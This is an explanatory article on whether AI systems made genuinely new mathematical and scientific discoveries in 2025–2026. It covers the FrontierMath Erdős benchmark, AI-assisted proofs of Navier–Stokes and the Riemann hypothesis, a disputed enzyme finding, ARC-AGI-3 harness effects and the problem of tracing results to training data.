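How good the model needs to be depends on the problem. Running a weak model many times was the cheapest way to beat the published bound in one inequality, and it cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, the weak model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

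People still choose the problems and write the scorers. Georgiev and colleagues say preparation usually took no more than a few hours per problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

A model can also appear to solve an open problem by finding an existing solution that others had overlooked. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

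Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a more careful test for Epoch AI in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computation, 72 hours and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

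In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more conjectures, bringing its total to five. It solved two of the five every time it tried, in ten attempts altogether, but solved two others only once in three attempts each. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The computation cost more than $220,000 in total, including the failed attempts.

The score may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a good argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

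By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### A counterexample to Erdős's first serious problem

One of the conjectures that Astra disproved dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property. So does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which also has four members, but its largest number is 7 instead of 8.

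Erdős conjectured that if such a set has n members, its largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two give a fraction of 1/2, and {3, 5, 6, 7} gives 7/16. The best published construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any positive fraction ε, however small, there are such sets whose largest number is at most ε × 2ⁿ.

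Astra worked without human guidance but had Lean, Python, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It succeeded in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, so this solution doesn't count towards its benchmark score. Its argument uses linear algebra to build larger and larger square tables of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero, then turns these tables into sets of whole numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom think both successful attempts used essentially the same argument.

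The result was new, but it is less clear whether the ideas were. Linear algebra is a standard tool, and Bloom found the proof easier to understand after restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. They say mathematicians have not yet properly digested Astra's proofs.

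The origins of another AI proof are clearer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told the paper that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable work to build on for the second half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts. A model's solution to that half would be better evidence of new ideas.

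### How far others have checked the 2026 proofs

On 8 September, OpenAI released an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's model proved that they can, by describing a fluid, pushed by a smooth outside force, in which a vortex shrinks and spins faster without limit. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

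Two weeks later, mathematicians told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that they thought the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but not the argument in the paper.

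OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

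International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody can tell what kinds of problem the model still can't solve, or compare its success rate with Astra's on the Erdős conjectures.

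The most thoroughly checked of these proofs came from another company, Anthropic. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude on the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, specialists certified in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. Alpöge's colleagues soon cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

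Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he can't yet fully explain. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone.

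By early December, the Clay institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so none of the 2026 proofs could have qualified yet.

Together, these results are strong evidence that models trained on human text can go beyond existing human results. They are weaker evidence about effective support, because outsiders can't test whether the base models could already have found the proofs with enough attempts.

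### The disputed enzyme discovery

Outside mathematics, telling whether a result is new can be harder. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked it to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase.

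Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it for writing and coding. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on them. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no published description of the system.

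If Mestre is right about the dates, his group already knew what Claude found. Claude still found it without learning it from them if Anthropic is right about the training data. The result would be undermined as evidence of what the model can do only if his findings had leaked into that data, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says nobody has established that they did.

The discovery was also modest. Researchers had already identified the enzyme, so Claude's contribution was noticing the pattern beside it. Nobody has yet shown what the system does.

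### Unfamiliar games

Another way to look for new abilities is to put a model in situations it can't have seen before. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. In September 2026, the foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

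The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back. The foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history of moves. Such features can matter a great deal, because a player who learns on move 40 that a switch opens a door, but can't recall it by move 400, has to discover it again. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing models, and the 99.9% shows what Astra can do with tools designed for it.

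Either score is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models of any size reason poorly on problems unlike their training data, since Astra had to work out the rules of each game. But Astra may have trained on many similar games, and people write about exploring, guessing a rule and testing it. The scores show that Astra can apply such abilities to new material, but not that it acquired abilities its training data lacked.

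### Why outsiders can't tell where a result came from

A model's new proof could come mostly from what it read in pretraining, what it learned through reinforcement learning, or the search it did while working on the problem. Researchers could separate these with a few experiments, but they don't have what they need to run them on closed models.

| Possible source | Experiment | What outsiders lack |
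|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Give the base model the same tools and number of attempts | The base model |
| Reinforcement learning | Run the same search with versions saved before and after it | The saved versions and the training problems |
| Search while solving | Keep the model fixed and vary the number of agents and attempts | Access to unreleased models and enough computing power |
| Particular documents or user data | Remove them and train the model again | The data and the money to retrain |

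The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. OpenAI used thousands of agents and a model that was better at mathematics than Astra, so either could explain the success. User data could also have helped. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see the pair's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models.

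Outsiders can learn a little by trying the same problem on other models. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who said that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had since proved one of the results in ordinary chats. This suggests that Astra's particular training wasn't essential and that nobody had asked other models. But anyone who tries the problem after the announcement already knows that a model can solve it, which makes it much easier to decide what to ask and how long to keep trying.

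Even full access to the training data wouldn't always show whether a model's result is new. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the mathematician Terence Tao describes contamination with earlier literature as a matter of degree. It ranges from copying a published solution to combining known techniques as mathematicians do, which can be legitimate research.

### Training on the past

Researchers could get around the problem by training a model only on text written before some date and then testing whether it can make a later discovery. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping at 1911 and seeing whether the model comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The researchers would know the answer and that the model hadn't read it. They could also move the date back to see how much earlier work the model needs, and compare versions with and without reinforcement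 learning.

The main obstacle is the shortage of old text. A group at the University of Zurich has trained Ranke-4B, a set of 4-billion-parameter models with cut-off dates as early as 1913, on about 80 billion tokens of historical text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 400 times as much text. The Zurich models are meant for historical research, not for making discoveries. If a model that small failed to discover relativity, the failure would be weak evidence about what larger models could do.

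Later knowledge can also leak in through a scanned book that has a modern introduction or the wrong date. Reinforcement learning is another route, because people who know modern physics would have to choose the problems and the verifier. Even the question can reveal too much. Asking a model to reconcile gravity with the speed of light, for example, points it towards the problem Einstein had to identify for himself.

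The Erdős test works similarly, with a cut-off date of August 2026. The models tested can be any size and can learn from everything published before then, and a proof that doesn't exist yet can't leak into their training data. But people had already chosen and stated the conjectures, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can find a question worth asking.
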